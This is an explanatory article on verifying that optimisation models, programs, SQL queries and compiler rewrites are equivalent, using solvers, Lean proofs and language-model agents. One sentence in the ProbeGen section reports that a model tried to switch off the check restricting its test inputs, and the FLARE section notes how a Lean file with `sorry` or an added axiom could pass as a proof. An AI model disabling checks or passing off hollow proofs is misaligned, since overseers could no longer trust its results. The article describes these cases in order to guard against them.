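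Each of these checks produced evidence from a solver, yet each was less accurate than a verdict with no evidence behind it. A label such as "solver-backed" or "verified" is therefore little guide to a tool's accuracy unless the reader knows which claim the solver tested. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* also points out that comparing optimal values reveals nothing when the models have no feasible solution, and can take a lot of computation for hard whole-number models.

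SOVER tests a much stronger claim than EquivaMap and can use nonlinear correspondences, so it would probably avoid several of these errors. But it checks one size at a time, and with five cities it would correctly pass the three faulty constraints. To catch them all, someone would have to think to test it with two cities and with three.

### What a rejection means

Suppose the language model had matched the plants' variables wrongly, pairing s with a and r with b. Z3 would find a counterexample to that matching, because making 6 and 4 units is feasible in the original but s = 6 breaks the rule that s must be 10. The two models are still equivalent, but SOVER reports a mismatch. The SOVER paper identifies this as the method's main weakness, and it caused the one error on the nonlinear pairs.

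A user can often tell whether the rewrite or the correspondence is wrong by putting the counterexample into words. "The first plant makes 10 units but has room for only 6" describes a real fault in the rewrite. "The total output is 6 because the first plant makes 6" makes no sense when the second plant is making 4, so the correspondence must be wrong. If neither reading is clear, the result is inconclusive, and another proposed correspondence may settle it.

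How to treat an inconclusive result depends on how the answer will be used. Astorga and colleagues count two candidates as different whenever the solver can't decide, which only leads to some repeated work. The same rule would do more harm to a company checking a faster version of its production model, because the company could throw away a good rewrite.

Solving time also limits this approach. Z3 was quick on the test pairs, but those models are small. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that the time can grow exponentially for industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables and constraints, and the search for two differently ranked points needs two copies of every variable. They stop Z3 after ten seconds. Zhu and Xu's checker has a longer time limit, but it ran out of time on at least one question for 144 of the 686 candidates that ran.

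The fixed size is harder to overcome by running the solver longer. SOVER can represent some numbers with symbols. If the plants' costs are p and q, the rewrite's objective is (p + q)s/2 + (p − q)r/2, which becomes pa + qb for any costs. But someone must still fix the number of plants before Z3 can start, and separate checks can't cover every possible number. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal note that covering them all would take a further argument, such as a proof by induction.

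## Having a model prove that two optimisation models always agree

Unlike SOVER's solver, a Lean proof can leave the number of plants, cities or products as an unknown n and so cover every size at once. FLARE, which Robbins and colleagues released in August 2026, has a language model write such a proof.

### What the proof has to show

FLARE uses the same definition as the direct judge, FLARE-NL. Robbins and colleagues call the relation a constructive reformulation because anyone who claims it has to construct four rules, called maps, that connect formulation A to formulation B. The parameter map converts A's data into B's, the forward and backward maps convert solutions in each direction, and the objective map, φ, converts A's objective values into B's. The backward map has to run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

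Write f(x) for the objective value of a solution x in A, and g(y) for that of a solution y in B. The maps must meet five conditions for every permitted set of data:

1. If x is feasible in A, then forward(x) is feasible in B.
2. If y is feasible in B, then backward(y) is feasible in A.
3. g(forward(x)) = φ(f(x)) for every feasible x in A.
4. g(y) = φ(f(backward(y))) for every feasible y in B.
5. φ is strictly increasing, so u < v always gives φ(u) < φ(v).

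Together, these conditions guarantee that the backward map turns any optimal solution of B into an optimal solution of A. Suppose both formulations are minimisation problems, y is optimal in B, and backward(y) is not optimal in A. Then A has a feasible solution x with f(x) < f(backward(y)). Applying φ to both sides gives g(forward(x)) < g(y). But forward(x) is feasible in B, so y cannot be optimal.

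An older definition, from Audet and colleagues in 1997, requires only that optimal solutions of B lead back to optimal solutions of A. That is harder to prove directly, because it involves reasoning about which solutions are optimal when the data are unknown. Proving the five conditions takes only checks on constraints and some algebra on the objectives.

### Two ways to describe a tour

The travelling-salesman problem has two standard formulations. Both use a variable x_ij that is 1 if the tour goes directly from city i to city j and 0 otherwise. Both minimise the total distance and require one arrival and one departure per city. These constraints don't guarantee a single tour, since six cities could form two separate loops of three.

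Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson's 1954 formulation forbids separate loops directly. For every group of two or more cities that leaves some city out, it requires fewer journeys within the group than there are cities in it. With 20 cities there are about a million such groups, so in practice a solver adds these constraints only as needed.

Miller, Tucker and Zemlin's formulation, from 1960, gives each city a position u_i in the tour. City 1 has position 1, and the others have positions from 2 to n. For every two different cities i and j other than city 1, it requires:

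```
u_i − u_j + n·x_ij ≤ n − 1
```

Let A be the 1954 formulation and B the 1960 one. They use the same data and distances, so the parameter map and φ change nothing. The forward map numbers the cities in the order of the tour, starting from city 1. The backward map discards the positions.

The forward map gives a feasible solution of B. If the tour goes from i to j, then u_j is u_i + 1, and the left side of the constraint is exactly n − 1. Otherwise x_ij is 0, and two positions between 2 and n differ by at most n − 2.

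For the backward map, suppose a solution of B contained a loop of k cities that misses city 1. When the constraints for the k journeys in the loop are added up, each position appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the positions cancel and leave nk ≤ (n − 1)k, which is false. So every loop passes through city 1, and since the tour leaves city 1 only once, there is only one loop. No smaller group of cities can contain a loop, so the solution meets the 1954 constraints.

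The argument never uses a particular value of n, so one proof covers every number of cities.

### From two descriptions to a certificate

The user gives FLARE the parameter map and, for each formulation, a description in words and formulas, plus a Python program that solves it. An agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results, does the rest. The main test used Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

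The agent first writes both formulations in Lean, including the assumptions about the data. It then decides whether B is a reformulation of A under the given parameter map. If its answer is yes, it fills in a Lean record with the four maps and a proof of each of the five conditions. While it works, it can use Lean to check what remains to be proved at a given line, try several next steps at once and read the error messages.

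According to the instructions, a nontrivial proof usually takes more than 100 lines and several rounds of corrections. The agent may stop early only if it has concrete evidence that B is not a reformulation. It may not change the parameter map or add assumptions. If the proof needs an assumption that the description lacks, the agent must report that and stop.

After the agent finishes, a separate program checks its work, because a Lean file can compile without containing a real proof. Lean accepts a file with only a warning if the word `sorry` stands in for any step. It also lets an author declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, which could be the claim in question. The checking program has Lean list every axiom the proof depends on, and rejects the proof if the list contains a trace of `sorry` or anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

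Lean does not check that the backward map runs in polynomial time. Robbins and colleagues left this condition out because it would make the proofs much longer, and they found no slow backward maps in their experiments. The omission could still matter elsewhere, because Lean accepts a map defined as "some solution with the right objective value" with no method for finding one. A user who plans to convert solutions should therefore read the backward map, which is quick to do in the travelling-salesman example. A certificate also depends on the agent translating both formulations into Lean correctly.

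Robbins and colleagues have published the code for FLARE, along with scripts that repeat their experiments.

### Results on 54 pairs

The test collection, FormulationBench, has 20 problems, 109 formulations and 89 pairs, of which 63 are equivalent. Five problems come from the EquivaFormulation collection by Zhai and colleagues, and seven from EvoCut. The other eight are practical problems that Nathan Ferchtandiker and colleagues had formulated in an efficient and an inefficient way. (Version 0.4.0 of *formulation-bench*, the package that distributes the collection, had 116 formulations and 96 pairs, so counts depend on the release.)

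The experiments used the same 54 pairs as the direct judge's test. The table shows how many equivalent pairs each model failed to prove.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Equivalent | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost per pair, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquivaFormulation | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.63 |
| EvoCut | 28 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 | $1.12 |
| Ferchtandiker and colleagues | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | $2.65 |
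| **All** | **54** | **42** | **0** | **1** | **11** | **$1.18** |

No model produced a false equivalence. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 6.85 minutes a pair, and its most expensive pair cost $8.02. GPT-5.6 Sol took about as long and cost about the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 13 cents a pair but took 23 minutes, and eight of its 11 failures were due to the 30-minute limit. Each model ran once and used a different programming tool, so the differences may not be due to the models alone.

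The practical problems cost the most because their proofs need more mathematics. Many of the proofs rely on well-known results about networks that Lean's standard libraries don't yet contain, so the agent has to prove those results from scratch. The cost should fall as the libraries grow.

The 12 correct rejections are weak evidence of FLARE's ability, because it rejects any pair it has not proved equivalent. An agent that gave up immediately would also have rejected all 12. The 42 proofs are stronger evidence, but they may overstate FLARE's ability. Every equivalent pair in the collection already has a Lean proof, which makes the labels unusually reliable but excludes equivalent pairs that nobody has yet managed to prove.

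### The direct judge did as well for less

Claude Opus 5 also made no errors on these pairs when it judged them directly, and it was about 30 times faster and 25 times cheaper than FLARE.

Asking for a proof helped one of the other two models and hurt the other. GPT-5.6 Sol missed two equivalent pairs in each run as a direct judge but only one when it had to write proofs. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 6 per cent of equivalent pairs as a judge and 26 per cent as a prover. It could often recognise an equivalence that it couldn't prove in half an hour.

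With a proof, the user doesn't have to rely on a judge's track record. Even a perfect score on 12 non-equivalent pairs leaves room for a fairly high error rate, because a judge that wrongly accepted one such pair in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of getting all 12 right. With a certificate, errors can still come from the Lean translation or from Lean itself. The certificate also contains the backward map, which the user needs to convert solutions of the new formulation into solutions of the old one.

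Robbins and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with FLARE-NL screening candidates quickly and FLARE certifying the ones that people intend to use.

### Cuts that exclude valid solutions

While building the collection, Robbins and colleagues ran FLARE on EvoCut's 43 cuts (extra constraints) and on Ferchtandiker's eight pairs. FLARE failed to prove five of the cuts and four of the pairs, and the researchers then worked out by hand what was wrong.

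Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) present EvoCut in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP*. MILP, or mixed-integer linear programming, covers linear models in which some variables must be whole numbers. By default, EvoCut checks that a cut keeps a stored best solution on two instances, then measures how much the cut helps a solver on ten others. Yazdani and colleagues do not say that the cuts are proved, and they recommend that an expert review each one before anyone relies on it, with a formal check where possible.

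The cut x_ij + x_ji ≤ 1, applied to every pair of cities, forbids going from one city to another and straight back. With two cities, the only tour is 1 → 2 → 1, so x₁₂ and x₂₁ are both 1. This tour satisfies the whole 1960 formulation. Each city has one departure and one arrival, the positions are 1 and 2, and the position constraint doesn't apply because there is only one city besides city 1. But x₁₂ + x₂₁ is 2, so the cut excludes the tour and leaves the problem with no solution.

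The cut is valid when there are three or more cities. Going from one city to another and straight back would close a loop of two cities and leave at least one city outside it. Either that loop or a loop among the remaining cities would then miss city 1, and the position constraints forbid any loop that does. Changing the description's assumption from n ≥ 2 to n ≥ 3 would therefore make a proof possible.

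This fault would not affect a real user, nor would the fault in the two triangle cuts, which fail only with three cities. Yazdani and colleagues tested a set of cuts, including the two-city cut and one of the triangle cuts, on 54 standard problems with up to 250 cities. Within 2,000 seconds, a solver came within 0.001 per cent of a proven optimum on 35 problems with the cuts and on 26 without them. For all 54 problems, the cuts kept the optimal tour that a longer run had found.

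The two remaining faults are more serious. They concern a puzzle about covering an N-by-N grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. One cut requires the square to the left of each hole to be the bottom-right corner of a tile. The other requires the square to the right of each hole to be the top-left corner of one. In these two 3-by-3 plans, each letter marks a tile and each dot a hole:

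```
excluded      allowed
 . b d         . b b
 a . d         a . c
 a c .         d d .
```

The plan on the left is the published counterexample. Next to the middle hole, tile `a` continues into the row below and tile `d` starts in the row above, so the plan violates both cuts. It uses four tiles, and no 3-by-3 plan uses fewer, so the cuts exclude an optimal solution.

The plan on the right also has four tiles and satisfies both cuts. At this size, the cuts therefore preserve the minimum number of tiles but exclude at least one of the best plans. The 3-by-3 instance also meets the five conditions for a constructive reformulation. Every plan has four, five or six tiles, and at least one plan of each size satisfies the cuts, so the forward map can replace an excluded plan with an allowed one of the same size. The counterexample shows that the cuts are invalid as cuts, but it doesn't show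 whether they ever change the minimum on a larger grid. Both cuts come from the first version of the EvoCut paper, and a later version uses a different cut for this puzzle.

### Rewrites that describe a different problem

Two of Ferchtandiker's four failed pairs contain real errors. In the air-traffic problem, planes earn rewards for being at certain locations at certain times. The inefficient formulation counts the reward in every period that a plane spends at a location, while the efficient one counts it only on arrival. With one plane, one location and two periods, and a reward of 1 in each period, the inefficient formulation always gives a total of 2, but the efficient one gives 0 or 1.

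If both formulations use the same data, that small instance rules out a constructive reformulation in either direction. Conditions 3 and 4 ensure that φ maps the achievable objective values of A exactly onto those of B. Because φ is strictly increasing, it maps different values to different values. A reformulation therefore requires both formulations to have the same number of achievable values, but here one has a single value and the other has two.

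The second error is in a problem about choosing hubs for United Nations disaster relief. The inefficient formulation assigns each region to a single hub, while the efficient one lets several hubs share a region. Suppose there are two hubs and one region with one person to supply. The first hub costs nothing but takes 2 units of time, the second costs 1 and takes no time, and the average time may not exceed 1. Splitting the supplies equally meets the time limit and costs 0.5. If one hub has to supply everything, only the second is fast enough, so the cost is 1. The two formulations are therefore not equivalent, though either might be what the planners want.

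The two World Food Programme formulations differ only on wasteful plans. The efficient formulation leaves out the purchase price of food shipped beyond what a camp needs and allows food to travel in circles, while the inefficient one includes that price and rules out circular routes. An optimal plan ships no surplus and sends no food in circles, so the efficient formulation is still a reformulation in Audet's sense. Both formulations are also easy to solve, so the stricter definition isn't meant for them.

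The last pair concerns an open-pit mine. Its rewrite is a deliberate relaxation that was never meant to allow exactly the same plans, so the proof should fail. Robbins and colleagues repaired the other three pairs and kept them in FormulationBench as equivalent pairs.

### When no proof arrives

A missing proof doesn't establish that two formulations differ. They may differ, but the agent may also have run out of time, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on eight equivalent pairs. The description may also lack an assumption such as n ≥ 3, or a different parameter map might work. FLARE doesn't try to prove that two formulations are not equivalent. A full proof in Lean would have to show that no forward, backward and objective maps could meet the conditions.

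Testing a small instance often settles the question faster. The counterexamples above need only two or three cities, a 3-by-3 grid, one plane or two hubs, and a person can check each by hand. After a failed run, it makes sense to try the smallest data that the description permits and compare the achievable objective values. A direct judge can suggest such an instance.

If there is no counterexample among the best solutions, the definition may be stricter than the user needs. Suppose a cut in the 3-by-3 puzzle banned plans with six tiles. All the best plans would remain, but the number of possible totals would fall from three to two, so the new formulation would fail the definition and no proof could exist. Someone who only wants a best plan could still use the new formulation. To certify that, they would need a proof of a weaker relation, such as Audet's, which FLARE does not attempt.

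## Checking a model's evidence about two programs

FLARE looks only for proofs. With two programs, it usually makes sense to look for a counterexample first, because running both on one input takes a fraction of a second. If no counterexample turns up, a language model can try to write a proof that a checker can go through step by step.

### Asking for an input that separates two programs

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, describe ProbeGen, a tool in which a language model reads two programs and writes code that generates inputs for them. ProbeGen runs both programs on each input and compares the outputs. If the outputs match on every input, ProbeGen gives them to the model, which tries again.

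Because the model reads the code, it can propose inputs on which the programs might behave differently. For `add_twice` and `add_double`, it could propose passing the same list twice, which a random tester would rarely do. The model also doesn't need to know the correct output for any input, as it would when writing an ordinary test, because the second program supplies the expected result.

Allamanis and Yin tried ProbeGen on about 10,000 programs that language models had written for LBPP, a collection of Python tasks with tests and reference solutions. To get a wide variety of mistakes, they prompted the models to play roles ranging from highly skilled engineers to tired or careless beginners. ProbeGen called Gemini Flash 2.0, a small model, at most 21 times per program. It found a difference from the reference solution in 24.3 per cent of the programs that had passed LBPP's own tests. After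 correcting for differences that didn't matter, the figure was 18.7 per cent.

The tests had accepted all of these programs, but a cheap model with a few attempts could refute nearly a fifth of them. Because of how Allamanis and Yin obtained the programs, this fraction is not an estimate of how often everyday AI-written code passes its tests despite being wrong.

### When a counterexample counts

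The correction was necessary because two programs can differ in ways that nobody cares about. ProbeGen found programs that behaved differently when the number of students was negative, and others that returned the same positions in a different order. Another case was harder to judge. Two programs counted how often one piece of text occurs in another, ignoring capitals. Greek has two lower-case forms of sigma, one of them used only at the end of a word. One program converted the whole text to lower case at once, which produced the end-of-word form, while the other converted each letter separately, which didn't, so their counts differed. A teacher marking homework would ignore this difference, but a company with Greek customers might not.

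ProbeGen therefore gives a language model the task, the input and the two outputs for each counterexample, and the model classifies the difference as important or unimportant. Without this filter, ProbeGen would have refuted about 43 per cent of the programs that passed the tests. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample of the remaining counterexamples by hand and judged 77.1 per cent of them valid, which reduces the figure of 24.3 per cent to 18.7 per cent.

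The filter is itself a direct judge. A user who has written down which inputs are permitted and which differences count can often replace the filter with a few lines of code that reject forbidden inputs and ignore order when comparing lists.

Each program must also give the same output every time it runs on the same input, or a difference between the two programs may be due to chance. Model-written test code should run in a sandbox, cut off from anything important. In one case, the model tried to switch off the check that restricted its inputs to the permitted types.

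### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

ProbeGen can't show that two programs are equivalent. Of the programs for which it found no counterexample, 12.5 per cent still failed LBPP's ordinary tests. Searching for longer helps, and Allamanis and Yin found that extra rounds of feedback were more useful than extra independent guesses. But they measured this on pairs for which an extensive search had already found a counterexample, so their estimates leave out pairs whose differences nobody has found.

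Database queries show how far away a counterexample can be. These two are in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM customers WHERE vip

SELECT name FROM
  (SELECT DISTINCT id, name FROM customers WHERE vip) AS t
```

The first query lists each distinct VIP customer name once, while the second repeats a name for every VIP customer who has it. They agree on every table with one row, and differ only when two VIP customers share a name. The example comes from *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), which also describes a much worse case involving VeriEQL, a checker that uses a solver to search all databases up to a size limit. In one part of VeriEQL's published tests, a fifth of the pairs it reported as "checked" are not equivalent, and two of those pairs differ only on databases with more than a thousand rows. *SpotIt* (2025), which extends VeriEQL to grade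 model-written queries, states that a verdict of "equivalent" means only that no counterexample exists below a fixed size.

Sometimes the right limit can be calculated. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that if two queries that combine and filter tables in certain simple ways differ at all, they differ on some database within a size limit calculated from the queries. For the VIP queries, the limit is two rows. A search that covers every database up to that limit and finds no difference therefore proves the queries equivalent. No such limit can be calculated for programs in general, because it would give a procedure for deciding whether any two programs are equivalent, and no such procedure exists.

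### Claims about two programs at once

Hoare logic is a way of proving claims about one program. Each claim has the form "if this is true before the program runs, that is true afterwards". Relational Hoare logic, which Nick Benton set out in 2004, extends this to two programs. Each claim then has the form "if the two programs' variables are related in this way before the programs run, they are related in that way afterwards".

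Take these two programs, where the first returns `x` and the second returns `y`:

```
x = 0; i = 0          y = 0; i = 0
while i < n:          while i < n:
    x = x + 1             y = y + 2
    i = i + 1             i = i + 1
x = 2 * x
```

The variables `x` and `y` are different for most of the run, so a proof can't simply claim that they stay equal. The useful relation is that `y` is twice `x`, and that `i` and `n` are the same in both programs. Three checks then prove equivalence:

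1. After the first line, `x`, `y` and `i` are all 0, so the relation holds.
2. Suppose it holds at the top of the loops. Because `i` and `n` agree, either both programs go round again or both stop. If they go round, `x` grows by 1 and `y` by 2, and y + 2 = 2(x + 1), so the relation still holds.
3. When the loops stop, `y` is twice `x`. The first program then doubles `x`, which makes the two equal.

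The argument covers every value of `n` without running either program. A loop invariant is a relation that holds every time the programs reach the top of their loops. Finding one can take insight, but each check afterwards is a small algebra problem that a solver can often do. Each step must also establish what the next step needs.

### A right verdict with a false step

Wang and colleagues asked language models to write proofs of this kind. They start with an example in which the models' verdicts were right but their explanations fell short. The two programs work out one row of an image of the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal. For each pixel, they start with x and y at 0, repeat a calculation until a limit stops it, and count the repetitions. The optimised version stores x² and y² for reuse and computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y², which is the same thing. It also resets x and y at a different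 point. With the calculation left out, the programs look like this:

```
original                        optimised
x, y = 0, 0                     x, y = 0, 0; first = 1
while px < width:               while px < width:
    ...                             if first == 0: x, y = 0, 0
    px = px + 1                     ...
    if px < width: x, y = 0, 0      px = px + 1
                                    first = 0
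```

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged the pair three times and correctly answered "equivalent" every time. In one explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly stated that x and y have the same values in both programs whenever they reach the top of the outer loop. In a run that Wang and colleagues worked through, the first pixel takes x from 0 to 1, 2 and then 5, while y stays at 0. The original program resets both before it returns to the top, so it arrives there with (0, 0), while the optimised version arrives with (5, 0) and resets them afterwards. The explanation's next step describes the two resets correctly, which contradicts the step before.

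GPT-6.1 Sol avoided the false statement by omitting how the programs' variables are related between one reset and the other. Its pixel-by-pixel argument that the programs stay in step depends on that relation.

The correct relation at the top of the loop has three cases:

- Before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both programs.
- Between pixels, they are 0 in the original and can be anything in the optimised version, which is about to reset them.
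- After the last pixel, they are equal, because neither program resets them again.

In each case, the programs' other shared variables, such as the running total, also agree. A model can't leave this relation out of a formal proof, because the rule for loops requires one that still holds after every pass. Equality of x and y doesn't meet that requirement, since after the first pixel one program has reset them and the other hasn't. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to write a formal proof, it came up with the three-case relation itself, and the checker accepted all 87 steps.

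### Five models write proofs

Wang and colleagues then ran the full test on five models. They used 100 pairs of short programs, each pair written once in each of two invented languages, for 200 pairs in all. One language uses strange symbols for ordinary operations, such as a square for addition. The other also reverses its conditions, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. The invented languages made it harder for a model to rely on patterns learned from familiar ones.

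Each model first gave a verdict with an explanation in prose. In a separate task, it had to write a formal proof. Feedback, when switched on, listed the failed steps, and the model could then submit up to two revised proofs. A model could also state a claim as an assumption without proving it, and a solver then tried to confirm it. The last column of the table shows the average share of the two programs that these assumptions covered in proofs accepted without feedback. All figures are percentages.

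| Model | Correct verdicts | Proofs accepted, no feedback | Proofs accepted, with feedback | Code covered by assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 94 | over 97 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 54.5 | 97.5 | 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 53 | 79.5 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 40.5 | 73.5 | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 40 | about 50 | 94 |
| **All** | **90.6** | **56.4** | **79.7** | |

The figure of about 50 for Qwen follows from the overall total and the other models' results. The lowest verdict score across the two languages was GPT-6 Luna's 66 per cent, in the language with reversed conditions.

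All 200 pairs are equivalent, so the first column measures only how often a model recognises a true equivalence. The study can't show how often a model would accept a non-equivalent pair, and a judge that always answered "equivalent" would get a perfect score. Mistral-7B, which classified almost every PolyHuman pair as equivalent, might well have scored higher on verdicts than four of these five models.

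On that measure, one model did better when asked for a proof and three did worse. With feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 195 pairs equivalent, but it recognised only 182 when asked for a verdict. GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen recognised more pairs than they could prove. The gap was widest for Qwen, which gave the right verdict on 97 per cent of pairs and could usually work out what both programs would return for a given input, but produced the fewest accepted proofs.

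The checker can reject a proof because of its format, even if the reasoning is sound. Of the 436 first attempts that failed, 170 were not in the required format, so the checker couldn't read them. Claude Opus 5.5 had this problem on 58 of its 200 first attempts, which partly explains why feedback raised its score so much.

Other proofs failed because a claim left out a fact that the model may well have been able to supply. In one pair, the first program sets w to c × f and the second sets it to c × 2. These are the same because f is always 2 at that point, but GLM-5.3's relation left that out. The solver refuted the claim with c = −3 and f = −1, which give 3 and −6. No real run reaches those values, so the programs are still equivalent even though the proof is wrong.

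Feedback also made some results worse. The published breakdown implies that 303 failed attempts ended in an accepted proof, but that about 70 tasks with an accepted first attempt ended without an accepted proof. Between rounds, the system asked the model to replace its assumptions with proofs, and some of those proofs probably introduced errors.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models as judges of single claims from their own proofs. The models' verdicts matched the solver's 98.8 per cent of the time, but most of the claims were true, so this rate could be high even if the models often accepted false ones. Of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6 per cent. This is the study's only evidence about how often the models accept something false, and it concerns steps in a proof, not whole pairs of programs.

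### Proofs that leave the work to the solver

An accepted proof can contain very little reasoning by the model. Without feedback, 38 of GPT-6 Luna's 81 accepted proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80 derived nothing about any statement in either program. In these proofs, the models assumed all the claims that mattered, and the solver confirmed them. This was possible partly because Wang and colleagues had kept only program pairs that the same solver could confirm. The same tactic would fail on programs too hard for the solver.

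After feedback, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both had proofs accepted for the same 146 tasks. Assumptions covered 6.6 per cent of the code in GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs and 76.6 per cent in GPT-6 Luna's. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 93 of the 146 tasks without assumptions, and GPT-6 Luna proved two.

The solver's confirmation of an assumption is weaker evidence than a derived step, because it generally covers only a limited range of numbers and a limited number of passes through each loop. Users should therefore check the list of assumptions in an accepted proof. If the list contains the whole program, the proof adds nothing to what the solver could have reported by itself.

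The models differ most in how they handle loops. Without feedback, GPT-6.1 Sol found a loop invariant in 77 per cent of its accepted proofs. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen did so in about 17 per cent, and in the rest of their accepted proofs they left every loop inside an assumption.

### Database queries

Language models now rewrite SQL queries to make them faster, and *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 such rewrites returned different results from the original. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) combines a language model with Lean to check whether two queries are equivalent. The system first tries a fixed set of proof techniques and a random search for a small database on which the queries differ. If neither works, a language model decides whether the queries are equivalent and supplies a Lean proof or a database as evidence. Lean checks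 this evidence, and the model gets at most five rounds to correct its errors.

They tested the system on two collections of query pairs:

| Collection | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs | Proved | Refuted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 393 | 4 | 112 | 0 | 285 |
| Literature | 35 | 29 | 27 | 15 | 22 |

Two thirds of the pairs ended without a verdict. The language model contributed only three of the 139 proofs, though it found seven of the 15 counterexamples. The model may have had too little time, or Lean may still lack too many basic facts about SQL.

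The proofs that succeeded cover databases of any size, which VeriEQL's checks can't. Suppose a query sorts measurements into groups and keeps only the groups in which the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. This condition is always true, so removing it doesn't change the result. Gadgil and colleagues proved the two versions equivalent in one step with Lean's mathematical library, whereas VeriEQL confirmed it only for tables of up to three rows before running out of time. Users can also state facts about their data, such as that a total always equals the quantity times the price, and each fact appears as an explicit condition in the theorem.

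The system treats tables and results as sets, so repeated rows don't count. The two VIP queries are equivalent under this treatment, although a real database would return lists of different lengths.

The table also leaves out 15 false refutations of Calcite pairs. In each, the random search returned a database on which the queries supposedly differed, but the queries were equivalent. Gadgil and colleagues traced the errors to their own description of SQL in Lean and discarded all 15, which they could do because they had an answer key. A user without one can load the counterexample into the real database and run both queries. Wang and colleagues take the same precaution with programs. Their solver uses 16-bit integers, which can overflow, so they rerun both programs with unbounded integers before accepting a counterexample.

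How much an undecided pair matters depends on the application. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes pairs of queries as equivalent, for use in testing database software. If the software returns different results for two queries that a prover has shown to be equivalent, the software has a fault. The system keeps only the pairs that the prover confirms. It can discard the rest, including the undecided ones, because the model can always propose more.

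### Compiler output

Compilers routinely rewrite programs, and a faulty rewrite can break correct code. The developers of LLVM, a toolkit used to build many compilers, check proposed rewrites with Alive2, which uses an SMT solver. Alive2 is often very quick, but it can run out of time on difficult arithmetic. It also handles only one size of number at a time and checks loops only up to a fixed number of passes.

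Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, built a system called Trivet to cover those cases. It looks for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. An ordinary program writes the routine parts of the proof in Lean, and the language model fills the gaps. For the counterexample, the model proposes specific values, and another program turns them into a Lean proof that the rewrite is wrong. Trivet stops as soon as Lean accepts either one. If Lean accepts neither, the result is inconclusive.

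Trivet checks a one-directional relation called refinement. Where the original code gives a proper value, the rewritten code must give the same value. But some LLVM operations don't always have a proper result. For instance, an addition that the programmer has promised will never overflow gives a special value called poison if it does overflow. Where the original gives poison, the rewritten code may return anything. The rewritten code may not return poison where the original gives a proper value, so a rewrite can be valid in one direction and invalid in the other.

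Liao and colleagues tested Trivet with GPT-5.5 on 148 rewrites, half of them valid, with a limit of two hours per rewrite. The table shows how many each tool settled correctly.

| Kind of rewrite | Rewrites | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one size of number | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, any size of number | 30 | 30 | can't check |
| Invalid, one size of number | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Invalid, any size of number | 30 | 30 | can't check |
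| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | not run |

The comparison with Alive2 favours Trivet, since Liao and colleagues chose half of the one-size rewrites because Alive2 couldn't settle them within its usual ten seconds. Alive2 needed less than a second for each of the 15 easy valid ones, while Trivet took about eight minutes. But Trivet had a real advantage on the hard ones. For whole numbers x and y, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 failed to confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

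Much of Trivet's success comes from the program that writes the routine parts. When GPT-5.5 had to write everything itself, it settled 26 fewer rewrites. On the loop-free rewrites that it could settle with or without the program, the program cut the average cost of a proof from $13.23 to $1.47 and of a refutation from $3.15 to $0.08.

Unlike the test by Wang and colleagues, this one has as many invalid cases as valid ones. Trivet accepted none of the invalid cases. Liao and colleagues didn't test a direct judge, though it would be an obvious comparison.

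The one rewrite that Trivet couldn't settle replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the multiplication x × n. For ordinary numbers the two always agree. But if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison, so the rewrite is wrong. None of the model's attempted counterexamples combined those two values, so Trivet reported no verdict.

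## What an accepted certificate can still miss

A verifier checks only the claim it is given, which may not be the claim the user cares about. A proof can be flawless even if the relation it proves is too loose, a language model mistranslated the specifications before the proof began, or the trusted specification contains a mistake. Most of the evidence for these problems comes from translations of mathematics into Lean.

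### Any two theorems are equivalent

Suppose a textbook states that the square root of 2 is irrational, and a language model translates this into Lean as "5 is prime". A checker takes a trusted Lean version of the sentence (the reference) and the new translation (the candidate), and looks for a proof that each implies the other. Li and colleagues use this pair to show what goes wrong. Such a proof exists, and it is short:

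```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

The first half shows that if 5 is prime, then the square root of 2 is irrational. The underscore marks the assumption that 5 is prime, which the proof never uses because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains the conclusion as the theorem `irrational_sqrt_two`. The second half proves the converse in the same way. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because any two statements provable in Lean are logically equivalent.

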